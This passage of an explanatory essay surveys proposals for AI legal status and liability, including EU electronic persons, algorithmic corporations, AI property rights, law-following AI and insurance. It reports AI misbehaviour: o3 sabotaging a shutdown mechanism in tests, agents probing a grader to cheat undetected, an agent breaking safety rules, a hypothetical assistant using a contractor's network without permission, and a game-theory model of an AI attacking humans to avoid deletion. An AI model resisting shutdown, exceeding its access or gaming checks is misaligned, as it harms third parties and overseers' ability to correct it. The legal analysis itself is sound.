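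If better evidence appeared, lawmakers could respond without creating a new kind of legal person. American states began protecting animals from cruelty in 1821, and animals are still not legal persons. A legislature could likewise forbid certain ways of treating an AI system while leaving it unable to sue, own money or be held liable for a cancelled contract. Senator Michael Kennedy, one of the Utah bill's supporters, similarly suggested that the state could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without giving it the rights of a person.

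## Should machines be given a legal status for practical reasons?

Legislators made companies legal persons because it was useful, and they could do the same for AI agents without deciding whether machines choose or feel anything. One practical reason to do so is that victims who can't find or successfully sue the people behind an agent could collect from the agent if it held money in its own name. Another is that the prospect of losing that money might change what the agent does, if it pursues goals.

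### From trustees to electronic persons

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. He imagined a program that at first only advises a human trustee and gradually takes over the decisions, until the human does little except sign. Someone setting up a new trust might then leave out the human to save the fee. One objection was that a trustee who mismanages the money must repay the loss, and a program has nothing to pay with. Solum answered that the program could be insured. That deals with payment, but an insurer could equally cover the people who installed the program, so it doesn't show that the program itself has to be the trustee.

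On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options, and said in the same resolution that for the time being a human had to be responsible. That May the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, objected that makers would have less reason to prevent harm if liability moved to the robot. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018. The Commission never proposed it, and in October 2020 Parliament itself called for liability rules making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU extended product liability to software instead.

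### Which AI did it?

The European proposal assumed that a court could identify the robot that had caused the damage. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that this may be surprisingly hard with AI agents. They imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small, cheap models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

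A court could count the assistant and its copies as eighteen agents or as one, or group them with the other companies' models. Some of the programs exist for only a few minutes. Others last for months and may receive new weights and instructions until little of the original remains. A copy can start with all, some or none of the original's memory. Investigators cannot settle how many agents there are by examining the models, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

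Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human or company that a victim might sue. "Thick" identification picks out the group of programs that share a set of goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever caused the harm. They explain thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for anything either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the penalty has to fall on Betty. If both are content as long as either succeeds, Anna may even confess so that Betty can carry on, and the penalty has to fall on both.

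Deleting the copy of the purchasing agent that cancelled the paper contract could fail in the same way if other copies shared its goal. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. This suggests that the existence of other copies affects how some models behave. But the prompt resembled stories in which machines fight to survive, and the models may have been continuing such a story.

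### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to register their names, and its managing agent would receive a secret digital key. Anything signed with that key would count as the A-corp's act. The managing agent could issue more limited keys to other agents, such as one that allows purchases up to $100. A supplier's computer could check these limits against a public registry in a fraction of a second.

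If the office manager's company had used an A-corp whose key authorised orders but not cancellations, the stationery supplier's system would have rejected the cancellation. A restricted login would have done the same without creating a legal person. The registry is more useful when the victim is a stranger, like the defence contractor in the internet example, who could find the A-corp that signed for the connection and then its owner, however many programs had taken part. The A-corp couldn't escape liability by arguing that one of its programs had exceeded its authority.

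This achieves thin identification with technology that websites and banks already use. For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on a prediction about incentives. Agents need computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp's money pays for it. The agent with the main key should therefore share control only with agents whose goals match its own. Suppose it is booking a flight to Istanbul, and a copy of the same model is booking one to Copenhagen. The first agent might let the second compare taxi fares but not buy plane tickets. A-corps whose managers trust the wrong agents will run out of money and close. Those that survive should behave like single agents with stable goals, and they should avoid causing harm because they would have to pay damages.

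Nobody has tested this prediction in a real economy. In an online simulation by Arbel and colleagues, language models adjust to changed legal payoffs, which is some evidence that penalties can work. The Hugging Face break-in shows how penalties can go wrong, because the agents were largely trying to learn about a grader that they expected to detect cheating. A system trying to avoid a penalty may comply, but it may also try to avoid getting caught. Competition wouldn't necessarily correct this, since an A-corp that steals undetected gains resources.

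Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and some customers prefer anonymous agents. They would eventually require agents to act through A-corps when doing anything of public or economic significance. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials, and those that didn't might share liability for any harm the agent causes.

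### Property for the machine itself

An A-corp's profits belong to its human owners. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, go further and argue that AI systems should be able to own property, make enforceable contracts and sue people who wrong them. They are writing about future systems that are at least as capable as humans and whose goals may conflict with ours. Their argument requires only that such systems respond rationally to incentives, not that they be conscious.

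Salib and Goldstein fear that under present law, people and AI systems would each have a reason to attack first. A company can delete or retrain a system whose goals it dislikes, so the system gains by resisting, which gives people more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model the situation with invented payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 for each side | 5,000 for humans, 0 for the AI |
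| **Humans leave the AI alone** | 0 for humans, 5,000 for the AI | 3,000 for each side |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little deterrence if it already expects deletion. Promising not to delete it may not help either, because keeping the promise would disadvantage humans and the AI can expect them to break it later.

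Humans and AIs both gain from trade. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would be. Courts could enforce these small contracts one at a time, though they couldn't enforce a treaty between humanity and its machines.

The calculation values distant gains as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this holds only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, endless trade is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds the 5,000 from a surprise attack only when *d* is below 0.06%. If an AI sees a 0.1% chance after every exchange that humans will cancel its rights and end the trade, endless trade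 is worth 3,000 to it, and it does better to attack. The payoffs are only illustrations, but they show how secure the rights would have to be. In Salib and Goldstein's own final model, a side that expects an attack still does best to attack.

Salib and Goldstein's argument bears directly on liability. A court can't fine an AI system that owns nothing or take away a licence it doesn't have, but once the system has property and contracts to lose, the court can match the penalty to the offence. They would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AI systems improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how much a breach helped the AI become uncontrollable, since the breach may not have harmed anyone yet.

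Some proponents of giving AI systems rights for safety reasons acknowledge that rights could help a dangerous system gather the resources to overpower people, and that a system strong enough to win easily would have no reason to trade. They still think it safer to grant rights too early than too late. But early rights might be hard to withdraw and could interfere with ordinary safety measures. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares this to a carmaker recalling a faulty model. If the faulty products were persons with fundamental rights, the recall would have to respect those rights. Companies have no such right to life, which is a reason to prefer a company-like status such as the A-corp to anything resembling human status.

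### Duties without rights

AI agents currently have no legal duties, but legislators could impose some without letting the agents own anything. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents duties about as broad as those of humans, without making them legal persons, and requiring developers to design agents that rigorously obey those duties. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order from its own user.

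Legal duties for machines could fill a gap in employers' liability, which depends on a wrong by the employee. If a software purchasing agent carelessly deleted another firm's records, a court could find that the agent had breached a duty of care. Legislators could make the deployer pay for that breach, as an employer would for a clerk's.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers a legal status for machines legally feasible and finds a precedent in Spain, which recognises entities without legal personality. Spanish tax law, for instance, puts duties on an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted. She is more doubtful about the engineering, because alignment research gives reasons to question whether models will keep obeying the law. The PocketOS agent broke a few explicit safety rules, and a whole legal code is much harder to follow. Since an agent with legal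 status would have no money, its victims would still need a claim against a person or company.

### Pomeranians and wolves

Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain start by asking who could pay. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their "canine agentic framework", inspired by medieval English law on animals. The framework sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

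| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives business advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but the city could still correct them and compensate anyone harmed. The chatbot was like a Pomeranian, a low-risk animal with an owner. Riskier systems, like pit bulls, need closer regulation. A system with no responsible owner is more like a wolf. Medieval communities largely tolerated foxes but set out to eliminate wolves since, as one of the researchers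 told Harvard Gazette (2026), a person bitten by a wolf has no one to sue.

The framework directs attention to the systems for which existing liability works worst, but it is easy to mistake an escaped pit bull for a wolf. Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI had built the agents and was running them. California was therefore able to identify a defendant. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state sued on November 16, 2026, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A system becomes a wolf only when nobody can trace it to such a company or the company no longer exists. Many foxes also have owners, because whoever runs a copy of an open model is its deployer.

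### A shield for the people behind the machine

In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue against creating electronic persons. They accept that a legislature could do so, but fear that people would use electronic persons to escape their own obligations. A company could place a risky agent in an electronic person with almost no money, collect the profits while things went well, and leave victims to sue the machine.

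They cite the International Tin Council, through which governments bought and sold tin to steady its price. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court later held that the council was a separate legal person and that its creditors couldn't make the member states pay its debts. If governments can leave creditors unpaid in this way, the maker of a purchasing agent certainly could.

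Bryson and her co-authors also argue that nobody could hold an electronic person to account as they would a human being. A company can't go to prison either, but its directors can. Shruti Rajagopalan traces this reliance on accountable humans back two thousand years in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Roman associations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers have all been legal persons, but they always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents, and that the real problem is enforcement.

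Arbel and colleagues can answer part of this. Every A-corp has a human owner on a public register, and its signed records show which key authorised each step. But the owner may know nothing about a step the agents took, and a signature doesn't explain why they took it. The owner also has limited liability, so she normally loses only what she put into the A-corp. She can take its profits as dividends, which leaves less to compensate future victims and gives the agents less to protect.

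Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if an A-corp has too little capital or conceals a fraud. American courts don't do this readily. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi injured a pedestrian in New York. The company that owned it had two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance, and its owner, William Carlton, held shares in ten such companies. The state's highest court held that splitting a business up and keeping little money in each part did not by itself make him liable. An owner could find it much easier to register ten A-corps than to run ten taxi companies.

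People may not need a new statute to build such a shield. In 2016 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that an American could form a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human owner. Matthew Scherer disputed that this would work but accepted that a program could effectively control such a company. An A-corp statute that required a named owner would be stricter than current law as Bayern reads it.

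### Insurance and minimum assets

A legislature could require an A-corp to hold enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it might do, but the two requirements have different effects. Suppose an A-corp has a 1% chance each year of causing $500,000 of damage to a neighbouring business, and a precaution costing $1,000 would remove the risk. The expected damage is $5,000 a year, so the precaution is worth taking. Whether the A-corp would save money by taking it depends on how much the A-corp itself could lose if the damage occurred.

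| What the A-corp has | Expected yearly cost of skipping the precaution | Does the precaution pay? | What the victim of an accident can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 and no insurance | $500 | No | $50,000 |
| $200,000 and no insurance | $2,000 | Yes | $200,000 |
| Full insurance at a flat price | $0 | No | $500,000 |
| Full insurance, priced by risk | $5,000 in extra premiums | Yes | $500,000 |

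Minimum assets of just over $100,000 would make the A-corp careful but leave most of a victim's loss unpaid. Full insurance pays the victim, but it encourages care only if the insurer can tell which agents are safe and charges accordingly. Insurers would find this difficult at first, because they have little experience with AI agents and the same agent can behave differently after an update. Requiring a large sum up front would also keep small businesses out.

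Insurance can pay victims without making the machine a legal person, which weakens the argument from unpaid victims. Car owners, for example, have to carry insurance even though cars aren't legal persons. Blycha and colleagues would build on this by registering each AI agent as a legal object that belongs to an identified person or company. They warn that strict liability would discourage people from using agents unless the law also gave them practical ways to manage and insure the risk. Hyperdimensional is sceptical of any framework designed in advance, and its *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* recommends adapting agency law, the rules on acting for someone else, as cases arise. Courts can do that without new legislation, but they can't create a registry, and without one a victim who doesn't know whose agent harmed her may never be able to sue.

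The proposals differ in how much liability they leave with humans.

| Proposal | Is the machine a legal person? | Human liability |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons, 2017 | Yes, in the long run | A human responsible for the time being, with later arrangements unsettled |
| A-corp | The company is; the agents running it are not | Owners risk their stake, and also answer for their own wrongdoing |
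| Salib and Goldstein's rights | Yes, for contracts, property and lawsuits | Remains, though they expect it to fail once AI can work without oversight |
| Law-following AI | No, but it has duties | Still needed to pay victims |
| Canine framework | No | Central wherever an owner exists |
| Registered legal objects | No | Stays with the identified person or company |

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for an A-corp's owners, partly because it would encourage people to register their agents, but they say legislators could make owners fully liable if experience showed that victims needed it. Owners would then have little reason to register voluntarily, so the law would have to require registration. If owners were fully liable and insured, victims would no longer depend on the A-corp's own money, and the remaining argument for making it a legal person would be that penalties might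 influence the agents inside it.
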